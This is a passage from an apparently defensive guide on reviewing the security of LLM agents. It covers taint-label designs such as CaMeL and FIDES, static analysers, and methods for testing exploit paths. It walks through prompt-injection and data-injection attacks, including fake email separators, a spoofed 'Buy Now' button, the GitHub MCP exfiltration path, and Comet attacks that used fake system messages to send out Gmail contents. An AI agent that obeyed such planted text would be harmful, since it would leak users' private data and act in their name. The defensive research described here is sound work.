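CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al., Microsoft) both avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. They combine labels with the dual LLM pattern.

Suppose a user asks CaMeL to summarise their last three emails and send the summary to their manager:

1. The planning model reads the request, and nothing else, and writes a program that carries it out.
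2. Code runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them in variables, with labels.
3. The program passes the emails to a quarantined model. Code stores the summary in another variable and gives it the joined label of the emails.
4. Before sending, code compares the labels with the policy for the email tool. If the manager isn't a permitted reader of all three emails, the message doesn't go out.

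The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) from data flow (the values they use). The planning model never reads a result, so CaMeL can't handle a request like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", which requires reading the list before planning the work.

FIDES can handle some of these requests because its planning model chooses one call at a time. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

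1. The planning model calls the email tool. Code labels each field of the result and replaces the untrusted ones with variable names, while trusted fields stay visible.
2. The planning model has a quarantined model check the hidden text for a meeting request and limits the answer to true or false.
3. The planning model looks at the answer. The answer's label is still U, but it also records that the value is only true or false, and a policy can accept so small an amount of outside influence.
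4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the variable's name. Code replaces the name with the variable's labelled contents, then checks the labels, and runs the tool only if the call satisfies the policy.

The planning model can also read a whole email. If it does, its context becomes U, and the code blocks any later call that requires a trusted decision.

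The true-or-false answer in step 3 carries one bit of information. A choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so the support agent's eight ticket categories carry at most three. FIDES ranks types by this capacity, from true-or-false values at the bottom, through fixed lists, to free text at the top. A policy might accept an untrusted category but refuse an untrusted sentence because it could contain an injection.

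### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment and planted an injection in the data the agent would read. Scripts checked whether the agent had completed the user's task and the attacker's.

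The table gives their GPT-4o results. The percentages are tasks completed when no attack was present.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

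Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent about 84%. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, because o1 made better use of the variables. Some of the remaining failures are by design, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

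The zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This meant the test couldn't show what happens when someone forgets to label a field. The zero also excludes three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's scripts recorded as successes and the researchers reclassified after inspection. Across all the agents, the reclassified cases included attempts the checks had blocked, Slack messages the policy allowed, and attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. A shop might well object to an attacker's message going out in its name, even if it contains no private data.

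Other researchers measured a larger drop in task completion with CaMeL. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL completed half as many tasks as an undefended agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in its strictest setting with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The researchers had extended its policies to cover the final answer to the user, which may account for part of the drop. Both designs also need extra model calls, so they use more tokens.

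### What changed in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons hide the main benefit. An unprotected agent in real use has to get a person's approval before each consequential action, but the benchmark lets it act freely. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could finish without approval. With the o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks alone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their new design, Prudentia.

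Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes the label to T. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, an agent that simply read the email would need approval for each job, but one endorsement lets it do all ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

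Endorsement also makes a careless click more dangerous, because one "yes" to an email with a hidden eleventh job approves that job too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any malicious call. This is hard to accept, because people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. Kolluri's team leaves the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggests that it show the labels, which attackers can't alter.

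*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the dual LLM pattern in a different way. Willison's quarantined model has no tools, but with labels, a secondary model can have tools that code restricts once the model has read untrusted data. The model could still look up a parcel's status, for instance, if the policy allowed that in an untrusted context.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses tools that read and send data in a single call. In its example, a tool fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. An ordinary check allows this because the context holds nothing confidential before the call. APPA has developers declare the label that a tool's result will have. Before the tool runs, code combines the context's label ℓ with the declared label d and checks the combined label, ℓ ⊔ d. It checks the actual result again before adding it to the context.

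When APPA refuses a call, it also lists the permitted ways to proceed, such as approval for that one call, a registered function that removes sensitive details, or a temporary branch that reads the untrusted text and returns only a value of a fixed form. Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64.2% to 91% of tasks completed. They built one of the two test suites themselves, and they acknowledge that a compromised branch can still return a false value from the permitted list.

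### A labelled run of the support agent

Ana, a logged-in customer, files a ticket saying that order 5512 is late. An employee asks the agent to deal with it.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee | T | Anyone |
| Ticket text | read_ticket | U | Ana and staff |
| Category, "late parcel" | Second model, from the ticket | U, one of eight options | Ana and staff |
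| Order number, 5512 | Second model, from the ticket | U | Ana and staff |
| Record of order 5512 | Order database, using the number from the ticket | U | Ana and staff |

The shop wrote the record in the last row, but the result also carries the labels of Ana's ticket, because the ticket determined which record the code fetched. Under the rule Costa and colleagues use, a tool's result takes on the labels of its arguments as well as those of the data it reads.

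The main model receives the request and the category. The policy allows the category through because a choice among eight options can't hold an injection. The order number stays in a variable, which the model passes to issue_refund. The policy accepts this untrusted argument on condition that issue_refund verifies it, because requiring every argument to be T would block every refund. The tool's code takes Ana's identity from her login, loads her orders from the database, and confirms that 5512 is among them. It then limits the refund to what she paid, minus anything the shop has already refunded.

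The number stays U even after it passes the check, which shows that Ana placed the order but not that the parcel is late. A tool for changing delivery addresses would need its own check. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) states the general principle that untrusted data may fill in an action the user has authorised, for example by supplying an order number, but can't add an action, a recipient or a permission. A value also doesn't gain authority by being repeated. If the refund receipt repeats "5512", the number still came from Ana, although the payment system printed it. The principle works best with a specific request. "Deal with this ticket" doesn't settle whether the employee authorised a refund, so the shop's policy has to.

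The agent then writes to Ana. Code supplies her address, and she is a permitted reader of everything in the message. If a fault had put Ben's record into the draft, the permitted readers would have been {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}, so code would have blocked the email.

Labels also protect against later changes. In the version without labels, a developer reopened all three attack paths with one line of code that added a free-text summary of the ticket. With labels, the summary would carry the label U and the type "free text". Once the main model read it, the context would be untrusted and issue_refund would stop working, which the developer would notice the same day.

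### False data in a permitted action

An attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. Choi and colleagues describe agent data injection, in which the model mistakes an attacker's text for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a tool's result. The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information.

In their email example, the body of a message contains an imitation of the punctuation that separates emails, followed by a fake email from Alice. The mail software correctly treats all of it as body text, but the model interprets it as two emails, one of them from Alice. Escaping the punctuation, the usual remedy for injection into ordinary programs, doesn't solve this because the imitation needn't be exact. With GPT-5.2, the attack worked in 41.8% of cases when the software had escaped the quotation marks, and in 38.8% when the attacker used dollar signs instead.

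The attack worked on real products. In one case, a fake product review imitated the list of buttons that a browser agent receives, and gave a harmless-looking button the identifier of "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser all clicked it. ChatGPT Atlas didn't, because it gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. In another case, a stranger's comment on a GitHub issue appeared to come from a maintainer, and three coding agents ran the command it recommended.

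They then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tested several defences with GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% |
| Classifier on incoming text (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Plan-then-execute (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without label policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with label policies | 23.1% |
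| Limits on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% |

AgentDojo's original injections, which do contain instructions, succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same undefended model. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure even if about half of the data injections still worked on its agent.

With label policies, CaMeL stopped only two more of the 108 attacks than it did without them. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, so the value passed later checks as if it were trusted. The strict setting, which also tracks how data influences the choice of actions, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. With random suffixes, the agent completed 83.3% of them but stopped far fewer attacks.

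Ana could use the same trick to make her ticket look like two tickets, and the second model might return the wrong order number. The number would still be U, and issue_refund would still accept only her own orders. The check works because it doesn't depend on the model understanding the ticket.

### Policies that are too loose or too strict

A policy can let harm through even if the code enforces it perfectly. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to go out if it satisfies either the trusted-action policy or the permitted-flow policy. Under that rule, an injected message with no private data can go to anyone, so an attacker could ask a shop's customers for card details from the shop's own address. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, although a link or image in a reply can carry data out. Developers may also exempt tools that look read-only, such as fetch_url.

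Labels can miss information that leaks through the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent contacts the courier only when it finds a fraud warning on a customer's account. The message may contain nothing private, but the courier can infer the warning from receiving it. FIDES tracks data that moves into an argument, but not this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would require banning almost every visible action after the agent has read anything private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) treats the gap as more serious, noting that such leaks can be efficient when data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model.

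If a policy is so strict that it blocks ordinary work, people have to approve the exceptions, and approval fatigue sets in. The reviewer can ask for a week's record of blocked calls. If employees approved nearly all of them within seconds, the approval step provides little protection, and someone should either narrow the policy or change the agent's job.

### What to check in the code

Labels are usually attached by wrappers, small pieces of code around each tool. The reviewer compares the labels with the map from the start of the review, field by field. If customers typed some of the fields in a customer record, a single label for the whole record is wrong unless it is U. An email's sender counts as trusted only if the mail server authenticated it. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a description from an outside server needs its own investigation.

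Labels can disappear at any step that turns a labelled value into plain text, including summaries, log entries, error messages and conversions between formats. CaMeL's bug was in the step that extracts values, which any task involving untrusted text is likely to use. A reviewer can repeat the test with an unusual word in a ticket, this time inspecting the label on every variable that contains the word or derives from it.

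The reviewer should test memory across two sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential forecast on one day and copies it into a report three days later. FIDES loses track of the forecast because its labels last only as long as the session. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, reconnects the two events by saving each note's origin along with its text. It reads logs after the fact, so it can find such a path but can't block it. The reviewer should have the support agent save a note from a ticket, then start a new session and check whether the note comes back labeled U.

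The reviewer should also find out who wrote each policy and who can change it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this role to an authorised user, an administrator or the developer, and does not allow outside content to widen permissions. Some products have a model write the policy for each task. Choi and colleagues know of no practical method that does this accurately for detailed policies, so the reviewer should read a sample and check that the model had no untrusted text in its context when it wrote them. It also helps to ask each tool's owner to explain its policy in a sentence. If the owner of issue_refund says "only for the customer's own orders" but the code checks only that the order exists, the policy is wrong even though the software enforces it.

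Finally, the reviewer should find out what happens to a value with no label. Treating it as trusted by default is dangerous because each new tool then starts out exempt from the checks. Treating it as untrusted is safe for integrity, but the code also needs a record of who may read the value. APPA marks such values "unknown" and lets them move around until a check depends on the missing part of the label. A function that the developers registered in advance may then supply a label, within a fixed limit. If no such function applies, code refuses the call. The reviewer can test this by adding an unlabelled tool to a copy of the agent and passing its output to issue_refund as the order number. If the call goes through without verification, the reviewer should report the missing label as a finding.

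## Using automated tools to find risky paths

Tracing paths by hand is manageable for an agent with five tools but slow for one with fifty, and someone has to repeat it whenever a tool changes. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can do part of this work. Analysers for agents start from either the list of tools an agent can use or the source code of the agent and its tools.

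### Why ordinary static analysis falls short

Developers have long used a form of static analysis called taint analysis to find SQL injection. The analyser marks a visitor's input as "tainted", follows it through each assignment and function call, and reports a flaw if the input reaches the database as part of a command. This works because the code specifies every step the input takes.

An agent's code doesn't show the most important step, which is the model's choice of what to do at run time. The support agent's program contains five functions, a list that offers them to the model, and a loop that runs whichever function the model names, but no line passes a ticket to send_email. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents. One can search the web and hand its task to the other, which can send email. The code connects the web to the email only through declarations: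 a list of tools for each agent, a permitted handoff and a shared memory. The model's output at run time determines whether the first agent searches, whether it hands over the task, and whether the second agent sends anything.

An ordinary analyser cannot track data through a call to the model. If it assumes that no data passes through, it misses every prompt injection. The usual solution is to assume that any tool's output may reach any other tool through the model. This over-approximation deliberately includes more paths than the agent will ever take.

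The number of paths grows quickly under this assumption. Suppose an office assistant has 30 tools, of which ten return outsiders' text, ten return private data and ten can send data out. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible three-step paths for stealing data, not counting longer ones.

Many of the reported paths will be false alarms. Some can't happen, because code keeps text from outsiders away from the model that chooses the tools. Others are harmless. The repaired support agent can still read a ticket, look up a customer and send an email, but code ensures that the email goes only to the customer whose record was looked up. An analyser that checks only which tools exist will report this sequence as data theft.

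### MCP and the GitHub case

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects a client inside the agent to servers that offer tools. When the client connects, the server sends it each tool's name, description and input specification. The client puts these in the model's context, but the model never receives the tools' code. The client then sends the model's tool calls to the server and returns the results.

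Any agent with an MCP client can use any compatible server, so in a few minutes a user can assemble a combination of tools that no developer has reviewed.

In 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub's MCP server. The attack followed this path:

1. The attacker files an issue containing an injection in a public project.
2. The project's owner asks an agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the attacker's text through the server.
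3. The agent uses the same server to read the owner's private projects, which the owner's credentials allow.
4. The agent opens a pull request in the public project that contains the private data, so anyone can read it.

Each tool worked as designed. The danger lay in the sequence of calls, so an analyser that checked each function separately for bugs would have found nothing.

### Toxic flow analysis

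The attack led Invariant Labs (2025) to propose toxic flow analysis that July. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would breach security. The firm argues that a security analysis has to consider every combination of tools, because the agent might use any of them.

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes software that builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. The graph can also include records of calls that agents have actually made. The software labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive the data it handles is, and whether it could send data out. It then searches the graph for dangerous sequences, such as those that complete the lethal trifecta, and scores them. In the GitHub case, reading issues would be labelled as untrusted, reading private projects as sensitive, and opening pull requests as able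 to send data out.

Neither announcement explains how the software calculates the scores or reports how many of the flagged flows are real. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an outside opinion published in the consultancy's regular technology survey, rates the method "Assess", calls it promising but still at an early stage, and offers no measurements.

The method first appeared in MCP-scan, the program that preceded Agent Scan. According to Snyk, Agent Scan searches a computer for the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. It connects to the MCP servers listed in those files, retrieves the tool descriptions, and checks them both locally and through Snyk's own service. It looks for injections hidden in descriptions and skills.

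To retrieve descriptions from servers on a client's machine, Agent Scan has to start them by executing whatever commands the configuration file contains. It asks for consent before each one, but Snyk advises using a disposable environment for configurations from third parties. Agent Scan also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, so a reviewer should check beforehand whether the client considers them confidential.

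The result depends on the quality of the labels, and tool descriptions are often a poor basis for them. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned a security restriction. MCP has optional annotations that can mark a tool as read-only, for example, but only 325 of the tools had any. One tool on the Markdownify server was described as converting a web page to Markdown, with no indication that it would also fetch pages from the server's private network.

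The support agent's fetch_url would probably cause the same problem. If a description such as "loads a web page" led the software to label it only as a source, the scan would miss two of the original agent's eight paths, the ones that send customer records out in a web address.

### Analysers that read source code

Source code shows details that a description leaves out, such as a check on the customer number. Four recent research tools analyze source code, each with its own definition of a source and a sink.

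Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) released Agent Audit, an open-source tool that parses Python code and nine kinds of MCP configuration file. It treats function parameters, model outputs and incoming web requests as sources, and operations that run code, execute commands or query a database as sinks. It also searches for exposed passwords and keys, and for configurations that give a server access to too many files.

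It traces data only within a single function, so it can't follow a ticket from one tool to another. Instead, it treats every tool's parameters as suspect because the model fills them in. This finds tools that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled them, but leaves the reviewer to work out which attackers could reach them.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score and hides findings that score below 0.30. A finding inside a tool starts at 0.90. If the tool contains something that looks like a safeguard, the software multiplies the score by 0.20, which on its own would reduce it to 0.18 and hide the finding. The software counts a type check as a safeguard, but confirming that a value is text doesn't make it safe to run as a command, so a reviewer should look at the hidden findings too.

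TaintP2X, which He, Wang and colleagues present in a paper for the ICSE software engineering conference in April 2026, can follow data from one function to another. It treats the model's output as the source. The tool recognises 97 standard ways of calling a model, and uses an LLM to identify wrappers that developers have written around them. Its 236 sinks include functions that run commands, open files, query databases and make network requests. It traces forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and keeps the paths where the two searches meet.

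The tool then uses an LLM a second time to remove likely false alarms. The LLM discards paths where the prompt is fixed, since an outsider couldn't influence the output, and paths where it judges that a check makes the data safe. On 4,772 open-source projects, the tool produced 95 correct reports and 168 false ones without this pruning, and 78 correct and 36 false with it. Pruning removed most of the false alarms but also some real flaws. He and colleagues count four, although the fall from 95 to 78 suggests 17.

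One of its findings shows that a security check can be present in the code and still fail. The coding program gpt-engineer lets a model choose which files to edit. Its code checked that every file path began with the permitted folder, but did so before resolving any "../" steps, which move up to a parent folder. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore name a path that began with the permitted folder but led to a file elsewhere on the computer.

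AgentFlow covers the agent's structure, which TaintP2X doesn't model. It parses Python programs built with any of five common frameworks, finds the declarations that connect agents with tools, memory and one another, and maps those connections as a graph. It also records approval steps. A path counts as risky if text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the text can enter that tool's arguments. Starting only from prompts is too narrow for indirect injection, because the injection arrives in a tool's result. The graph includes tool results, so a reviewer could write a second query that starts from them.

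Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 projects and checked 100 of its reports by hand. They judged 27 to be false alarms, but 25 of these described a real flow of data to an operation they considered harmless, such as reading a file (13 cases) or a database (seven). By that standard, an alarm about lookup_customer would also be false because it only reads the customer table, but a reviewer concerned with data theft would want to see it.

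*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents AgentSecGraph, the newest of the four tools. Cui argues that finding a dangerous operation establishes very little. For example, three tools might all run a shell command, but the first passes the model's text straight to it, the second replaces the text with a fixed command, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. AgentSecGraph traces backwards from each sensitive operation, including file access, network requests and calls to external tools, to any input that the agent or an outsider could supply. It records the safeguards it finds on the way. It parses Python fully and traces TypeScript and JavaScript more roughly.

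It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 projects, and found evidence that such an input could influence 41.15% of them. The share was 84.14% for writing files but only 11.28% for calls to external tools, which matter most in many agents. Cui presents these operations as places to look, not as vulnerabilities. He reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours by hand, and existing safeguards made 20 of them acceptable under the conditions he tested.

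| Tool | Known flaws found | Reports that were correct | New flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 (95.24%) | 40 of 46 (86.96%) | None reported |
| TaintP2X | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 78 of 114 (68.4%) | 101 paths in 75 projects; maintainers confirmed 7 flaws and fixed 5 |
| AgentFlow | Not measured | 73 of 100 sampled | 238 projects flagged |
| AgentSecGraph | Not measured | Not measured | 1 confirmed by the author, 1 awaiting disclosure |

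The percentages aren't comparable, because the teams used different programs and different definitions of a correct report. Zhang and colleagues wrote Agent Audit's benchmark themselves. More than half of its 42 flaws were exposed credentials or faults in MCP configurations, which general-purpose analysers such as Semgrep don't specialise in, so Semgrep's score of 10 out of 42 was predictable.

There is no overall figure for the flaws AgentFlow misses, but its developers inspected 100 unflagged agents that had powerful tools and found a risk in nine. AgentFlow flagged only 4.4% of projects, so if powerful tools are common in the rest, it could easily have missed more flaws than it found.

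All the figures in the table come from the tools' own makers. The best outside check comes from TaintP2X, which submitted 40 reports to the projects concerned and received seven confirmations. The other 33 weren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers may not have replied. No independent group appears to have repeated any of these tests.

### Bills of materials and audit graphs

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a known flaw. An agent bill of materials adds the agents, models, prompts, tools and memory stores. For a security review, the connections between them matter more than the list. It is much more useful to know that one agent can use both a web search tool and an email tool than to know only that the company has both tools.

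Most existing products record few of these connections. Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three of them on 100 projects. Trusera's product produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or tools. Drako's product listed agents and tools but didn't link them. Cisco's found 22 relationships, nearly all between an agent and its model, while AgentFlow found 1,008. The AgentFlow team ran this comparison itself, and the number of relationships doesn't measure accuracy, because a product that reported false ones would also score well. A reviewer can use such a bill of materials as a first draft of the inventory, then check a sample of its connections against the code.

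In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the name Agent-BOM for a graph that also records what the agent did. One layer holds the agent's models, tools and stored memory. The other holds the events of each run, including the inputs, the model's goals and stated reasoning, and its actions. The researchers argue that ordinary bills of materials omit these events, while logs record them without showing how an outsider's text led to them.

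An auditor queries the graph in four steps. Suppose the support agent has emailed customers' refund records to a stranger because of a note it saved from a malicious ticket the day before. The auditor starts at a suspicious point, here the email, and traces backwards to the note and then to the ticket. Next, the auditor traces forwards from the note to find which other sessions loaded it. Finally, the auditor checks the recorded attributes, such as who wrote the ticket and whether anyone had authorised the recipient, to decide whether this was a breach.

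The researchers built a plugin for OpenClaw that creates the graph, and they report that it reconstructed four staged attacks, including one through memory and one that spread between agents. A test on four attacks of their own design can't establish how often reconstruction would fail. The record of the model's reasoning may also be misleading, because a model's stated reason for an action may not be what caused it. The main limitation for an architectural review is that the events show only paths that some run has taken, and a new agent has no recorded events.

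### What the tools miss

| Tool | Input it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan | Agent configurations, skills and MCP servers it can start or contact | Risky combinations of tools, suspicious descriptions | Limits inside a tool's code, effects that the description omits |
| Agent Audit | Python code and MCP configurations | Dangerous operations in tools, exposed keys, broad file access | Flows between functions |
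| TaintP2X | Python code | Model output that reaches a dangerous function | Harmful functions that aren't on its list |
| AgentFlow | Python code that uses one of five frameworks | Which agents can reach which tools | Custom wrappers, tools added while the program runs |
| AgentSecGraph | Python, TypeScript or JavaScript code | Inputs and safeguards around each sensitive operation | Long flows, whether a safeguard works |
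| Agent-BOM | Records of real runs | How an attack moved through sessions and agents | Paths that no run has taken |

Permissions set outside the code are a problem for every tool that reads source code. For example, the database determines how much of the customer table lookup_customer's account can read, and none of the four code analysers checks the database. AgentSecGraph has a field for privileges but found no explicit evidence to fill it in any of the 23,866 operations. The reviewer has to get this information from whoever administers each system.

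Changes made after a scan are harder to catch when an outside company runs the server. Agent Audit can compare a server's tools with a saved baseline, and Agent Scan can repeat its scans at regular intervals in the background. But neither check would detect a change to the server's code that left the tool descriptions the same. A malicious server might also give the scanner a different description from the one it gives the agent. Some agents label data at run time, and these labels don't depend on the descriptions being up to date, provided that the labelling rule treats everything from an outside server as untrusted.

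Wrong labels also affect code analysers, which rely on a list of functions labelled as dangerous. Most such lists cover functions that run commands, open files and query databases. They are unlikely to include a shop's own issue_refund function, though it is the support agent's most direct way to lose money. The reviewer should add functions like this by hand, using the sinks already on the map.

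### Which work to give to a scan

A scan can do most of the clerical work. It can draft the inventory, list every combination of source and sink, and search the files for exposed keys. It can also repeat all of this after each change, which people rarely do. Agent Audit checked 22,009 lines of code in under a second, and AgentFlow took a median of about 14 seconds per project.

People still have to decide who could have written each input, because the code that reads a ticket looks much the same as the code that reads a staff memo. They also have to judge which data and actions matter to the business, whether a safeguard does what its name suggests, and whether a credential permits more than the job needs. In the GitHub case, a scan could have listed the path from public issues to private projects, but someone would still have had to decide whether an agent that handled strangers' issues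 needed access to those projects.

A clean report is weak evidence of safety until the reviewer knows what the tool can detect. The reviewer can test this by planting flaws in a copy of the agent. For the support agent, the reviewer could remove the check on the customer number, let the model choose the email's recipient again, and add a tool that sends data out but has a harmless description. If the scanner reports the same thing for the flawed copy and the repaired agent, the lack of warnings about other parts of the system is not evidence that they are safe.

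Teams also need a policy for false alarms, because people would soon stop reading reports full of them. Agent Audit lets teams suppress individual rules and report only findings that are new since an earlier scan. But if the shop suppresses the alarm about tickets and refunds because issue_refund checks each order, and a developer later deletes that check, the alarm will stay off. Each suppression should therefore name the line of code that justifies it and expire when someone edits the file containing that line.

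## Testing whether a suspected path can be exploited

A path on the map is a prediction that an outsider's text could cause a particular harm. The reviewer can check the prediction by attacking a copy of the agent.

### Turning a path into a test

Suppose the shop still runs the original support agent while it builds the redesigned one, and the reviewer wants to test the path from read_ticket through lookup_customer to send_email. The reviewer creates two test customers and a mailbox outside the shop. The second customer's record includes an invented phone number that appears nowhere else. The reviewer files a ticket containing an injection as the first customer, and a tester acting as an employee asks the agent to handle the ticket. The attack succeeds if the phone number arrives in the outside mailbox.

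The reviewer writes down that condition before the first attempt, to avoid counting a partial result as a success afterwards. The copy needs the same model, prompts and tools as the live agent, but its payment system should move no real money and its mail server should deliver only to the reviewer's addresses. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for browser agents, also restores the test environment to the same state before every attempt. Otherwise, a note the agent saved during one attempt could cause a success several attempts later.

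The check for success should look at the mailbox or the database, not at what the model wrote. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used code to check whether each attack had changed the simulated system, and compared the results with the verdicts of a second model acting as judge. Of the attacks on GPT-5 that the judge counted as successful, only 29.4% had worked. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes test software that reported many successes that were really refusals, because the refusals quoted the harmful phrase it was searching for. The paper calculates the share of reported successes that are real as

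πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

where π is the share of attempts that really succeed, η is the chance that the checker recognises a real success, and φ is the chance that it reports a success when the attack failed. The paper puts η at about 0.9 and φ at about 0.3 for common pattern-matching checkers. If 5% of attacks work, only about 14% of the successes such a checker reports are real. With a planted phone number in a mailbox, φ is close to zero.

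Limits in code need a different test, which can be run without an injection. For the redesigned agent, the reviewer can replace the model with a short script that outputs the worst tool call an attacker could want, such as a refund on another customer's order, and check that issue_refund rejects it. The result doesn't depend on the model or on the reviewer's skill at writing injections, but the test covers only the calls the reviewer thought of.

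### The Comet audit

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The firm ran the tests in April 2025 and described them in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. Comet's sidebar assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would.

The testers first mapped the system into two trust zones, fewer than in the firm's general model of browser agents. One was the user's own machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching web addresses, controlling the browser and searching the history moved data between the two. From this map, the testers suspected that an attacker could use the tools to take private data from websites where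 the user was logged in, or to act in the user's name.

The testers then built five attacks out of four techniques:

- instructions that claimed to explain how to summarise the page
- a fake security check for the assistant to complete
- text formatted to look like instructions from the system
- text formatted to look like a request from the user

In all five attacks, a user who was logged in to Gmail asked for a summary of the attacker's page, and the assistant sent the user's emails to the attacker's server. In most of them, the page directed the assistant to an address that redirected to Gmail. The browser opened the mailbox because the user was logged in, and the assistant sent the contents out in another web request. The source was a web page, the private data was the mailbox, and the sink was a web request. Closing this path would have stopped all five attacks, whereas a filter for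 fake security checks would have stopped only the attacks that relied on them.

Trail of Bits makes five recommendations to companies that build AI products:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust.
3. Test regularly with a library of injection techniques.
4. Give the agent only the permissions its job needs, and check what it can actually reach.
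5. Validate, sanitise and monitor the AI's input like any other user input.

The fourth limits the damage regardless of what the model does. How much the second helps depends on whether code enforces the separation, which the recommendation does not specify.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the account that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But in July 2025, three months after the audit, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found another attack along much the same path. Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security* how a hidden comment on Reddit made Comet's assistant read a one-time password from the user's Gmail and post it as a reply. Perplexity made a fix within two days, but a retest the next day found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the fix now worked, but more testing after Brave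 published the details on 20 August showed that it still didn't fully work.

Perplexity later released BrowseSafe, a detector in which a fast classifier checks web content and a larger model examines the cases the classifier is unsure about. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025), the company reports that BrowseSafe detects 91% of attacks, so it misses nearly one in ten.

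One attack in the audit used a fake system warning that contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concludes that the attack needed the mistakes to work, but it doesn't report how many times it ran each version, so some of the difference may have been chance. Either way, a tester who tried only the correctly spelled version could have recorded a failure on a path that was exploitable.

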